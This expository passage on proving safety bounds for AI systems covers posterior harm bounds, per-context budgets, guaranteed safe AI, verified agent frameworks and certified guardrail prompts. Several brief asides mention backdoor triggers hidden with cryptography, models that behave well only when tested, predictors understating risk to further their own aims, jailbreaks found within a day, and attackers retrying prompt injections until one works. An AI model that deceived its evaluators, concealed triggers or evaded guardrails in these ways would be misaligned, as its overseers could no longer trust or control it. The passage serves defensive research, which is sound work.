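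2. Rank the theories by posterior weight and keep the plausible ones. A theory counts as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it.
3. Find the plausible theory that assigns the highest probability of harm to the proposed action in the present context. That probability is the bound.
4. Refuse the action if the bound is above a chosen limit.

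Suppose the pharmacy assistant is about to tell a customer that two medicines are safe to take together. It has four theories of how the medicines interact, and α is 0.05. (The numbers are invented.)

| Theory | Posterior weight | Probability of harm | Plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.1% | Yes |
| B | 30% | 0.5% | Yes |
| C | 7% | 8% | Yes |
| D | 3% | 40% | No |

The bound is 8%, which comes from theory C. If the limit is 5%, the assistant refuses to answer, even though the plausibility-weighted average over all four theories is only about 2%. For another pair of medicines, theories A, B and C might all put the risk below 0.1%, and the assistant would answer.

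#### Why the bound holds

The proof relies on the true theory being unlikely ever to lose nearly all its weight. As data arrive, 1 divided by the true theory's posterior weight does not increase on average. A positive quantity with this property has probability at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior weight never falls below δ times its prior weight.

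If α is smaller than δ times that prior weight, the true theory's weight stays above α. The combined weight of any group of theories is at most 1, so the true theory always counts as plausible. The highest probability of harm among the plausible theories is therefore at least the true probability.

If the four theories in the example start with equal weights of 25%, an α of 0.05 gives 80% confidence, because 0.05 is 20% of 0.25. For 95% confidence, α must be below 0.0125. Theory D then counts as plausible, and the bound rises from 8% to 40%.

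The result combines a per-condition bound, which can be 0.1% for one question and 40% for the next, with uniform confidence. As long as the true theory remains plausible, the bounds are correct at all times and in all contexts together. Adding contexts doesn't reduce the confidence, whereas it can when each context has its own test. The data don't have to be independent or come from a mix that stays the same.

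Bengio and colleagues have a simpler version for independent data from a fixed source. It uses the single theory with the highest product of posterior weight and probability of harm. The bound holds once the true theory has the most weight and keeps it from then on, which happens at the same time for every context. But the theorem gives no estimate of that time, so a developer can't tell from it alone whether the bound already holds.

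#### The condition on the true theory

The guarantee depends on the true theory being in the collection with a prior weight above zero. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* objects that if it isn't, the bound provides no guarantee, not even an approximate one. For a system with open-ended uses, checking this condition means checking that the system's picture of the world is adequate wherever harm might occur. The essay argues that this is the original safety problem in another form.

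The objection is right about open-ended systems, and Bengio and colleagues state the condition themselves. They show that if the true theory is missing, the weight moves to the theories closest to the truth when the data are independent. But the closest theory overall could still be badly wrong about harm in a rare context. A developer might therefore forget a theory, but not a context, since the method doesn't require a list of contexts.

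The guarantee can also require a guardrail so strict that the agent can do very little. Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, which explodes if a payout is too high. The agent plays up to 25 rounds and starts with 1,024 equally weighted possibilities for how the arms pay. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected anything and explosions were common. With α close to 0, it rejected almost every action. For 95% confidence in this setup, the theorem requires an α below 0.00005, which is at the cautious end.

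With a large α, the estimated risk was at or above the true risk more often than the theorem guarantees, but mainly because of the less dangerous actions. When an action had a true 50% chance of causing an explosion, the estimate was usually too low, which a developer who checked only the overall rate would have missed.

### From single answers to a whole deployment

A limit that seems strict for one action can still allow a high risk over a series of actions. Even a guardrail given the true theory allowed many explosions when the limit was 10% per action. If each of 25 actions has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one is 93%.

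*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) addresses both this problem and the possibility that the predictor estimating the harm might have its own aims and understate the risk to further them. The paper calls a predictor disinterested if it has no stake in the outcomes its predictions bring about. Training rewards it for matching the posterior probabilities given a fixed dataset, and never for what happens after someone uses a prediction.

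The follow-up measures risk in log-odds, which are ln(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it, with the guardrail in place, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit over the whole deployment. To bound the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, the researchers group predictors by how well they do on the training objective. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training. If training can multiply the dangerous share of any group by at most C, then the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most C × R at every step of training.

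The proof is short, so the strength of the result depends on C and R. The researchers expect R to be tiny because the harms they consider would require many coordinated underestimates. They expect C to be small because nothing in the training directly favours dangerous predictors. These arguments are theoretical, and the paper acknowledges that a search for dangerous predictors could refute the claim that R is small but could not establish it. The result also does not cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.

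The guardrail checks one answer at a time and withholds any that would raise the log-odds of harm by a set amount or more. Bengio and colleagues warn that many answers that pass this check could together have a large effect. Suppose the harm starts with a probability of one in a million and each answer adds 0.01 to its log-odds. If the increases add up, 1,000 answers add 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000 and raises the probability to about 2.2%. A developer could divide a total risk budget among the answers, but would first have to establish how their effects combine.

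Withholding an answer also has to be the safe option. The follow-up assumes that it is and leaves cases where withholding is risky to a separate analysis. Such cases are easy to find. In the painkiller example, withholding the figure from pharmacists caused a failure 10% of the time.

### Average limits and limits in every context

A drone's software must always choose some action during flight, so it needs a safe one for whatever conditions the drone meets. Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026), in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, study a program that chooses among ready-made controllers. Before each run, the program observes the conditions, such as the weight of the drone's load. Afterwards, it receives measurements of how well the chosen controller performed and how much the run reduced safety or comfort. It must learn which controller suits which conditions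 while keeping the expected reduction within a set limit.

If the budget applies to the average over contexts, the best policy may exceed it in some contexts as long as it stays below it in others. Suppose a drone carries a light load on half its flights and a heavy load on the other half. The cost is how far it overshoots its target height, and the budget is 1.75 cm. (The budget is from the paper's drone test, but the overshoots are invented.)

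| Controller | Light load | Heavy load |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 cm | 2.5 cm |
| Slow | 0.5 cm | 1.5 cm |

The fast controller's overshoot averages exactly 1.75 cm, so the program could use it on every flight and meet the average budget, even though the drone overshoots by 2.5 cm whenever the load is heavy. With a separate budget for each context, the program would have to use the slow controller on at least three-quarters of the heavy flights. But if the slow controller overshot by 2 cm with a heavy load, no mix of the two controllers would meet the heavy-load budget, though the average budget would still be easy to meet.

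The per-context guarantee therefore needs a stronger assumption. In every context, some controller, or a random mix of controllers, must keep the expected cost below the budget by a fixed margin. Pandit and colleagues say that in control engineering, a known safe fallback controller usually meets this condition. Under this assumption, the guarantee holds for any sequence of contexts, even one that an opponent picks. The guarantee for an average budget instead assumes that contexts are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and that the program is given that distribution.

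Even the per-context guarantee limits only the total excess over all runs, so individual runs can still go over budget. For a finite set of candidate cost models, the limit grows with the square root of the number of runs, so four times as many runs double the permitted total and halve the permitted average excess per run. Runs in a rare enough context could therefore all go over budget without breaking the guarantee.

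The total at least counts only the excesses. Guarantees for some earlier methods let savings in some rounds offset excesses in others, so a program could go over budget in half its rounds and still have a total near zero. In simulations of a drone and of a building's heating and cooling, the new method's total excess was six to nine times lower than that of two such methods. Both simulations used a budget averaged over contexts, so they are not evidence of how well the per-context version works. They do give an idea of how much a stricter budget can reduce performance. When the researchers cut the drone's budget from 2 cm to 0.5 cm, the lowest achievable loss, a measure of tracking error, rose from 0.116 to 0.292.

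### Thin evidence and missing contexts

The more closely a context matches one person's situation, the less evidence there is about it. Suppose the pharmacy chain runs 10,000 tests without a failure. If the tests are divided equally among ten contexts, each context has 1,000 tests, and the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.3%. With 1,000 contexts, each has ten tests and a bound of 26%. If every test is its own context, the bound is 95%. Group-by-group conformal methods, which control the error rate separately in each listed group, also need enough data from every group.

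Only the weakest bound holds for every context on the list, as with the chain's tests in English, Spanish and Welsh. If the chain keeps adding contexts, with less evidence for each new one, that bound can rise towards 100%.

Bounds for each listed context don't cover contexts that nobody listed. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* accepts that nobody can enumerate every driving situation, and asks for tests that cover all the essential ones. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) finds that experts can define a domain well when they understand the system and its environment, but struggle with complex real-world systems. It proposes deriving the domain from data instead, which helps only with conditions that the data reflect. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) notes that engineers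 often choose machine learning because they can't fully specify the domain.

A system can also lack evidence for conditions inside its stated domain. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) explains that a trained model only approximates its domain, with gaps where the training data were insufficient or wrong, and that it is therefore essential to know when the system is operating in such a gap. Gaps are easiest to detect when they involve conditions that somebody thought to measure. The weld inspectors' software can flag a photograph rotated by 40° because rotation is on their list. A photograph taken through a smear of oil might meet the limits on brightness, rotation and shift, and the safety claim would then seem to cover it even if nobody had tested the model on a dirty lens.

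## The case for one claim that covers every context

A bound that holds in every context stays true when the mix of contexts changes. The pharmacy chain's average failure rate rose when it expanded abroad, even though nobody had changed the assistant. If the chain could show that the assistant fails at most 0.1% of the time in any language, the average would stay at or below 0.1% wherever it opened shops. The chain wouldn't have to forecast who its customers will be, and a customer who writes in Polish could rely on the bound without knowing how many others write in Polish.

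A uniform claim also limits what an opponent can gain by choosing the context. People who want to get something dangerous out of the assistant won't spread their questions across contexts the way ordinary customers do. They will look for the context with the highest failure rate and keep using it. The failure rate they face is then the maximum of r(c), which a uniform claim bounds.

Opponents can also keep trying until an attempt succeeds. A uniform bound above zero slows them down but doesn't stop them, so people who worry about opponents often want a proof that the harm can't happen at all.

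### Guaranteed safe AI

The best-known programme of this kind is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), written by 17 researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. It proposes that developers of high-risk AI should have to supply a quantitative guarantee with three parts. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A world model describes how the system's actions affect the world. A verifier shows that the system meets the specification, given the world model. For the medicines assistant, the specification might be that no customer takes more than the maximum daily dose, and the world model would have to describe what customers do after reading an answer.

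The guarantee can be a proof that covers all inputs, a sound upper limit on the probability of breaking the specification, or an estimate of such a limit that becomes reliable as computing power grows. Only the proof rules out failure in every context that the model includes. A limit on probability could be an average across contexts, in which case failure could be more likely than the limit in some of them.

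Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't support high confidence that a system is safe, partly because it may face adversaries. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day. Someone could also plant a trigger in a model and use cryptography to make it very hard to find for anyone who doesn't already know it. And a system that can tell when it is being tested could behave well only then.

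Their other main argument is that the conditions of use change. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, they write, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles on similar roads. (The confidence in that bound is 63%. For 95% confidence, the bound would be three per million.) But human drivers who get used to such cars may start to drive more aggressively around them, and then the old record no longer applies.

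The paper also compares AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. This is good evidence for having a theory but weaker evidence for claims about every context, because a bridge is safe only up to a stated load.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm and causation are hard to define formally. They suggest using several specifications at once, learning a range of them, or defining harm separately for each kind of use. The last option moves back towards a separate claim for each context, since what counts as safe would depend on the context.

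### When separate bounds combine into one

A developer with a bound for each context may be close to a uniform claim. If there are finitely many contexts, the largest bound covers all of them, provided that every context uses the same safeguard and all the bounds hold at once. With infinitely many contexts, there may be no largest bound. If the bounds are 50%, 67%, 75%, 80% and so on, approaching 100%, each one is informative, but no number below 100% covers them all.

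Even a finite number of prompts can be too many to test. If a model reads text in chunks called tokens, and there are 100,000 different tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. One of them has the highest failure rate, but nobody can find it by testing each in turn.

#### A margin that varies continuously

Many contexts differ by a quantity such as speed or temperature, which can take infinitely many values. A common bound on the safety margin still exists if the set of contexts is compact and the margin varies continuously, without jumps. A range of numbers is compact if it is bounded and includes both endpoints. A continuous function on a compact set reaches its minimum somewhere in the set. So if the margin is positive in every context, its minimum is also positive, and every context has at least that margin.

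Suppose an automated car can detect obstacles up to 60 metres ahead, takes half a second to react and then slows by 6 metres per second every second. At a speed of v metres per second, it needs 0.5v + v²/12 metres to stop, so its margin is 60 metres minus that distance.

| Speed (m/s) | Stopping distance (m) | Margin (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.3 | 46.7 |
| 20 | 43.3 | 16.7 |
| 23 | 55.6 | 4.4 |
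| 23.9 | 59.55 | 0.45 |
| 23.99 | 59.955 | 0.045 |
| 24 | 60 | 0 |

At any speed from 0 to 20, endpoints included, the car has at least 16.7 metres to spare. It also has some distance to spare at every speed below 24, but no single positive margin holds for all of those speeds, because the range excludes 24 and the margin shrinks towards zero as the speed approaches it.

A jump in the margin causes the same problem. Suppose a long-range radar switches on at exactly 24 metres per second. The margin is then positive at every speed from 0 to 24, including both endpoints, but it still gets arbitrarily close to zero just below 24. Software often contains such switches, so engineers can't assume that the margin is continuous.

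The theorem also gives no value for the minimum. To bound it, testers who don't know the formula need a limit on how fast the margin can change. Up to 20 metres per second, this car's margin falls by at most 3.8 metres for each extra metre per second. If they test at every whole number of metres per second, every speed is within 0.5 metres per second of a tested one, so the true minimum is at most about 1.9 metres below the lowest margin they measured.

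#### All but a small share of use

Egorov's theorem, which Dmitri Egorov published in 1911, provides a common bound for all but a small part of the contexts. If a sequence of measurable functions converges at almost every point of a space of finite total size, it converges uniformly outside some set that can be as small as anyone chooses. All the functions here are measurable. With x spread evenly between 0 and 1, n = 459 is enough to bring xⁿ below 0.01 for all but the top 1% of x.

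The same reasoning applies to a system that improves over time. Suppose the pharmacy chain keeps correcting its assistant, and in every context the failure rate eventually drops below 0.1% and stays there, on a date that depends on the context. The group of contexts that haven't reached that date shrinks over time. No context stays in it forever, so the group's share of the deployment mix falls to zero. Once that share drops below 1%, a single bound of 0.1% holds for at least 99% of use.

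The theorem requires the total size to be finite. A fixed deployment mix meets this condition because its shares add up to 1. The theorem fails on the entire number line, which has infinite length. For example, a function could equal 1 between n and n + 1 and 0 everywhere else. As n grows, the function's value at each point eventually becomes 0 and stays there, but for every n there is still a stretch of length 1 where the function equals 1. A chain whose customers move on to a new kind of question every month could be in the same position, because they would always be asking a kind it hasn't fixed yet, even though it eventually fixes every kind.

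Egorov's theorem doesn't identify the contexts in the last 1%, or the date by which the others are safe. It also doesn't help against an opponent, who can draw every question from that 1%.

#### A case from cryptography

In one well-known case, the two quantifier orders are equivalent. Cryptographers judge many schemes by how an attacker's chance of success falls as the key gets longer. They call the chance negligible if, for every power k, it is eventually smaller than 1/nᵏ, where n is the length of the key. For example, 1/2ⁿ is negligible but 1/n³ isn't. The usual definition of security requires every efficient attacker to have a negligible chance of success, so each attacker may have a different bound. Reversing the quantifiers gives a definition that looks stronger, because it requires one negligible bound that eventually limits every efficient attacker.

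Mihir Bellare proved in *A Note on Negligible Functions* (2002) that the usual definition already implies the stronger one. The proof builds the common bound in stages:

1. List the attackers as first, second, third and so on. This is possible because each is a program, and a program is a finite text.
2. For each k, find a key length N(k) beyond which the first k attackers all have a chance below 1/nᵏ. Choose these lengths so that they increase with k.
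3. Set the common bound to 1/nᵏ for key lengths from N(k) up to N(k + 1).

The common bound is negligible because k keeps growing, and the attacker in position k stays below it from N(k) onwards.

The result depends on being able to list the attackers. It fails for the collection of all negligible functions, which is too large to list. Adding 1/2ⁿ to any negligible bound gives another negligible function that is always higher, so no single negligible function bounds them all.

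Even where the theorem applies, the common bound holds for each attacker only once keys reach a certain length, and that length depends on the attacker. For example, a program that contains a complete table of answers for 128-bit keys always succeeds against those keys, but it counts as efficient because the table stays the same size as the key length n grows. So Bellare's result gives no bound that covers every attacker at the one key length a bank has chosen.

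### Software that permits only certain actions

These theorems start from a bound in each context, and nobody has a useful bound for every prompt a language model might receive. Engineers can avoid this problem by proving a guarantee about the ordinary software between the model and the world. An AI agent acts through a framework, a program that turns the model's output into actions such as opening a file. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, to prove that a small framework called PocketFlow enforces a set of rules whatever the model outputs.

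The rules allow the agent to read files only inside a designated folder, to use only tools on an approved list, and to take no more than a fixed number of steps. The proof works like this:

1. Define the actions that the framework accepts. The interface they verified has four kinds.
2. Represent the model as a procedure with no content. Dafny then has to assume that the model may return any action of those four kinds at any time.
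3. Describe a simplified machine that follows the rules, and prove by induction that it never breaks them, for any sequence of actions.
4. Prove that the detailed model of the framework starts in a state that matches the simplified machine's, that each of its steps matches one of the machine's, and that a step is safe whenever the matching one is.

The guarantee therefore covers every sequence of accepted actions, including one that a hostile and very capable model has planned. The proof also holds for a new model, because it doesn't depend on any assumptions about the model.

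The charity from the first section has an agent that can read donors' records and send emails. If the charity proved that its software sends email only to staff addresses, it could truthfully say that the agent can't use that software to email a donor's details to a stranger.

Moon and Varshney assume that every effect the agent can have passes through the verified interface. A direct call to the operating system, a bug in Python or a hardware fault would bypass the interface. They mention Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that let a program gain extra privileges and went unnoticed for nearly a decade, and recommend also running the framework inside a sandbox.

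The value of the guarantee also depends on how narrow the interface is. If the agent is permitted to run any command, the proof rules out very little. PocketFlow's rules check which tool the agent uses, so if they allow an unrestricted email tool, they don't limit what the agent writes or to whom. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a guard with finer rules, written in the proof language Lean, that can depend on what has already happened. For example, it might permit one refund for an order and refuse a second.

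No rule about actions can guarantee that what a model says is true. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation because judging them means interpreting the model's words. That exclusion leaves out the main danger for the pharmacy chain. A verified framework could stop the assistant from opening another customer's records, but it would let through a reply with the wrong dose like any other.

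#### A rule that is true of nothing

Moon and Varshney had Claude models write the specifications and proofs, which reduced the labour but introduced a new kind of error. A model that can see the code may write a specification that merely describes what the code does. To prevent this, they hid the code from the model while it wrote the safety property. They also checked that each specification was well-formed Dafny, and that proofs failed when emptied out or given a deliberate mistake.

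For comparison, Moon and Varshney repeated the work with the code visible. One of the two test programs didn't fit the template for the safety property, and for that program the model left a field of the record blank. A rule that every entry in this field must be permitted was then true because the field had no entries. The specification passed all three checks and Dafny accepted the proof, even though nothing monitored the effect the rule was supposed to control. They propose a further check that each rule applies to at least one reachable case.

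### Proofs about every input to a library

Until recently, proofs took so much work that most of them were small. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs software on random inputs to try to make it crash. Each test calls a library at a particular entry point. Claude turned the tests into statements about all inputs and proved them for 239 entry points. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that for any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers build into the code).

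The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so random tests can try only a tiny fraction of them. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), formal verification uncovered hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Claude prepared fixes for them. The proofs run to about 180 million lines.

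Nobody has to read all 180 million lines. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model invents nonsense, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and makes the model try again. The checker, in this case the kernel of the long-established proof system Rocq, is a small program that people can examine closely.

The claim is limited to programs compiled for RISC-V, a family of processors, so it doesn't automatically cover the same library compiled for a laptop with a different kind of chip. The proofs treat each program as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory, and they rely on a model of how Linux behaves. OpenNET adds that the proofs leave out problems caused by multithreading, by linking to other code while the program runs, and by hardware that malfunctions. The claim also excludes files of 64 MB or more and applications that enter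 the library at some other point. A library that decodes a picture into the wrong colours without crashing can still satisfy the property.

The proofs are still impressive. Within those limits, an opponent can't crash any of the 239 verified programs by sending it a file under 64 MB, a claim that no number of random tests could support.

### The specification as the weak point

Critics of formal verification mostly accept that the proofs are valid and object to what people conclude from them. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe how Boris Cherny, an engineer at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 translate the code of a toolkit for building agents into formal language. A couple of short prompts produced 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus call this good news but say such a run doesn't yet establish whether the code is correct. They argue that as proofs become easier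 to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the right specification, model and assumptions. They work for a firm that sells verification, so they have an interest in that part staying hard, but there is independent evidence for their view.

*MAGS* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents write programs together with proofs that the programs are safe. Dafny accepted all 220 results: 100 programs for graphics chips, 100 for the command line and 20 for controlling robots. The researchers then ran a separate security check that the agents hadn't seen. Only 82 of the 100 command-line programs passed, though all 100 had valid safety proofs. The paper attributes the 18 failures to the quality of the formal description of what such programs do.

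Cryptographic software provides a real example. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) criticises the company Cryspen over a bug that made its formally verified library produce wrong outputs. The bug was in a lower layer that the library depends on, but Symbolic Software argues that this makes no difference to people whose systems were affected, and that Cryspen should have told its users. A week later, Bhargavan wrote in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026), on Cryspen's site, that it is important to be precise about such guarantees and to resist simplifying them for a wider audience. Cryspen had begun to revise its documentation accordingly.

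Both sides of that dispute have a point. A proof about one layer can be sound even when the layer below it is faulty. But "formally verified library" sounds like a claim about everything the library does, and users had no easy way to tell that it wasn't. Developers may not know exactly what a proof covers either. Gunton reviewed a project to verify parts of a RISC-V virtual machine in Lean. He found that it had established strong security properties, but he also describes gaps, beyond the known limitations, that came to light only afterwards.

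These objections are more serious for guaranteed safe AI than for a verified framework. A rule such as "read only files in this folder" fits on one line, and the people who rely on it can judge whether it is the rule they want. A rule that no customer takes a dangerous dose needs a model of how customers behave, including those who misread the answer or give the tablets to a child. Dalrymple and colleagues would have the model assume the worst wherever it is uncertain. That protects the guarantee, but an assistant that must be safe for every conceivable customer may refuse to tell even pharmacists the maximum dose.

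When the specification has to match something that already exists, engineers can at least test the match. As part of the same project with Theorem, Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of the Python language and proved that it follows a formal description of how CPython, the standard version, behaves. The researchers then ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both the interpreter and CPython itself. OpenNET reports that the results agreed in 99.95% of cases and that the differences were known edge cases. The proof covers every program in the subset, while the 99.95% is an average over only the programs generated for the test.

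## Does confidence in each context add up to confidence in all?

If the pharmacy chain calculates a separate 95% bound for each language, each bound has at least a 95% chance of being correct. The chance that all of them are correct, called their simultaneous confidence, can be far lower.

### A hundred languages

Suppose the chain offers its assistant in 100 languages and runs 1,000 tests in each. By the rule of three, a language with no failures gets an upper bound of 0.3%. Now suppose the true failure rate is 0.3% in every language, just above the exact bound of 0.299%. The chance that 1,000 tests find no failure is then 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. About five languages will show no failures and get a bound that is slightly too low. The rest will show at least one failure, which raises their bounds to 0.47% or more, so those bounds are correct. If the tests in different languages are independent,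 the chance that all 100 bounds are correct is about 0.6%.

This is the worst case, but the error matters little when the bound is 0.299% and the true rate is 0.3%. Larger errors are less likely, but with 100 languages they aren't rare. If the true rate is 0.5% in every language, any one language has only a 0.7% chance of a clean record, but there is a 49% chance that at least one of the 100 will have one.

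The union bound offers a remedy. The chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the separate chances, so if each of the 100 bounds has a 0.05% chance of being wrong, the chance that any of them is wrong is at most 5%. For a language with no failures in 1,000 tests, the stricter bound is the ε that solves (1 − ε)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.0005, which is 0.76%. Bringing it back to 0.3% would take about 2,540 tests in each language.

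The bound rises slowly with the number of contexts because it depends only on the logarithm of that number. With 10,000 languages and 1,000 clean tests in each, the bound would be 1.2%. The union bound also works when errors are related, as they might be if the chain translated the same 1,000 questions into every language. Knowing that the errors were independent would let the chain lower the bound only from 0.757% to 0.755%.

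### When the correction is unnecessary

Suppose the chain fixed its list of 100 languages in advance, and the assistant passed every test in all of them. One language has the highest true failure rate, though nobody knows which. The bound for that language has at least a 95% chance of being correct, and the largest bound on the list is at least as high. We can therefore be 95% confident that the largest bound, here 0.3%, holds for the worst language, and so for all the others. For the same reason, the twenty harm categories in the first section, with 520 clean tests each, do support a common bound of 0.57%.

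This is consistent with the worst case above. If the true rate were 0.3% everywhere, most languages would show failures, and the largest bound on the list would be well above 0.3%.

The chain does need the correction if it relies on several bounds at once. For example, the bound of about 0.4% on its average failure rate in the first section relied on the bounds for English, Spanish and Welsh all being correct. The union bound guarantees only 85% confidence that they are. To guarantee 95%, the chain can allow each bound a 1.67% chance of error, which raises the bound for Welsh from 9.5% to 12.8% and the bound on the average to about 0.55%.

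The correction also matters if the chain selects languages by their test results. Suppose it tests 100 languages and launches the assistant only in those with no failures. If the true failure rate is 0.3% everywhere, it will launch in about five languages, and the advertised bound will be wrong in every one. The correction has to count all 100 languages tested.

#### Pooling the tests

The chain could instead combine its results. With no failures in 100,000 tests, the 95% bound on the average failure rate is 0.003%, if every language counts equally. This is a hundred times lower than the bound for one language, but it still allows a rate of 0.3% in one language if the assistant never fails in the others. Unlike the common bound, it rules out a rate of 0.3% in several languages at once.

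If the one bad language accounts for 20% of real use, the average failure rate in use is 0.06%, twenty times the pooled bound.

### How many tests make every measured rate accurate

These calculations mostly assume that the tests find no failures. A developer whose tests do find some may want to know how far the measured rates can be from the true ones. In 1963, the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published an inequality that answers this for a single rate, and the union bound extends it to many:

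1. For n independent tests, the chance that the measured rate differs from the true rate by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²).
2. For K rates, the chance that at least one differs by that much is at most 2Ke^(−2nε²).
3. To keep this chance at or below δ, choose n ≥ ln(2K/δ)/(2ε²).

For 95% confidence that every measured rate is within one percentage point of the true one, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05.

| Number of rates, K | Tests needed for each rate |
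|---|---|
| 1 | 18,445 |
| 1,000 | 52,984 |
| 1,000,000 | 87,522 |

These numbers are large because the inequality holds for any true rate, including 50%, where measurements vary most. If a developer only needs to show that the failure rate is at most 1%, 299 tests without a failure are enough.

The total number of tests depends on what K counts. If the chain has 1,000 languages, it needs 52,984 tests in each, or about 53 million in total. If it has 1,000 versions of a filter for one language, it can test them all on the same 52,984 questions. Every version still has to process every question, but experts have to write and label them only once.

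Learning theorists call the property in the second case uniform convergence. It is uniform across the candidate systems, but each measured rate is still an average over the questions. Uniform convergence can therefore hold for all 1,000 filters even if each one fails badly on some kind of question.

#### Infinitely many candidates

The formula gives no answer when K is infinite, as it is for a filter that gives each message a danger score and blocks those that score above an adjustable threshold. The threshold can take infinitely many values, but the relevant number is the number of different blocking patterns they produce, which is only n + 1 for n messages with different scores.

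In the late 1960s and early 1970s, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis turned this idea into a general theory. The VC dimension of a class of filters, written d, is the largest number of messages on which the class can produce every possible pattern. For filters with a threshold, d is 1, because a threshold can block or allow any single message, but it can't block the lower-scoring of two messages and allow the other. Once n exceeds d, the class can produce at most (en/d)ᵈ patterns, where e is about 2.718. When n is much larger than d, this is far less than 2ⁿ, the number of all possible patterns.

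To use this, the proof compares the measured rate with the rate in an imaginary second sample of the same size, instead of with the true rate, which depends on infinitely many possible messages. The union bound then has to cover only the patterns on the 2n messages in the two samples. The number of tests needed is at most a constant times (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², so d takes the place of ln K.

The constants in such bounds are often larger than necessary. For thresholds, a sharper theorem shows that 18,445 attacks are enough to measure the share missed at every threshold to within one percentage point, the same number as for a single threshold. The problem is more serious for large neural networks. If a network can memorise any labels on its training data, its VC dimension is at least the number of training examples, so the bound is uninformative. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence*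 that a uniform convergence bound can be valid but numerically loose for models that fit their training data perfectly.

### Choosing a safeguard with the data that certifies it

Developers often test many safeguards and release the one that scores best, but the best score is partly luck. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, correct for this in guardrails that use a language model with a system prompt to decide whether to block each item. The researchers look for a prompt that lets through as many harmless items as possible while keeping the share of missed attacks below a chosen limit.

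Their simpler method, CPS, divides the labelled examples into three parts. An automatic optimiser uses the first part to write 20 candidate prompts. CPS uses the second part to calculate a Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the share of attacks each prompt misses. The researchers accept a 10% chance of error overall, which allows each of the 20 bounds a 0.5% chance of being wrong. CPS discards the prompts whose bounds exceed the limit and, from the rest, selects the one that lets through the largest share of harmless examples. The third part serves only as a final test.

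One of their datasets has 149 attacks for certification. To be certified as missing no more than 10% of attacks, a prompt can miss at most five of the 149. If the researchers had allowed each candidate the full 10% chance of being wrongly certified, it could have missed nine. Suppose that all 20 prompts miss slightly more than 10% of attacks. Each has about a 6% chance of missing nine or fewer, so if their errors were independent, the chance that at least one would pass is about 73%. With the corrected cutoff of five, it is about 4%.

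#### When the search depends on earlier results

A list fixed in advance may contain no prompt that passes. The researchers tested CPS on prompt injection (attempts to override a model's instructions) using two models, two datasets and three limits. In four of these twelve settings, CPS found no prompt it could certify. Their second method, CRISP, therefore keeps rewriting prompts for up to 20 rounds. In each round, it can propose one revision that blocks more attacks and one that lets through more harmless examples.

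These revisions depend on how earlier prompts performed on the certification data, so there is no fixed list for the union bound to cover. CRISP deals with this by limiting what the search can learn:

1. It calculates an upper bound from the training data as a guess, and rejects the prompt if that bound is above the limit.
2. Otherwise, it checks the guess against the certification data. If the guess is cautious enough, the search learns only that it passed.
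3. If not, the search receives a rounded figure, and the method charges this to a budget. When the budget runs out, the search stops.

Because the answers reveal so little, there is a manageable number of possible histories of answers, and the union bound can cover them all.

CRISP certified a prompt in all twelve settings. For prompt injection, every prompt that either method certified stayed within the limit on missed attacks in the final test. Jawad and colleagues also redivided one dataset 50 times and ran CRISP on each division. With a limit of 20%, it certified a prompt 49 times, and all 49 stayed below the limit in the final test, missing 9% of attacks on average. The guarantee requires prompts to stay within the limit only 90% of the time, so the method is cautious.

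More cautious prompts also block more harmless examples. With GPT-4o mini and a 10% limit on the same dataset, CRISP's prompt missed 2% of attacks but let through only 58% of harmless examples. CPS missed 6% of attacks and let through 84% of harmless examples. The original prompt missed 60% of attacks and let through 90% of harmless examples.

The guarantee covers every certified prompt at once, so a developer can switch between them without new tests. But it only limits an average, so a prompt could miss every attack of a kind that makes up 5% of the data and still meet a 10% limit. The guarantee also holds only if future attacks come from the same mix as the data, and it doesn't cover an attacker who keeps sending variants until one gets through.

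#### Many settings of one safeguard

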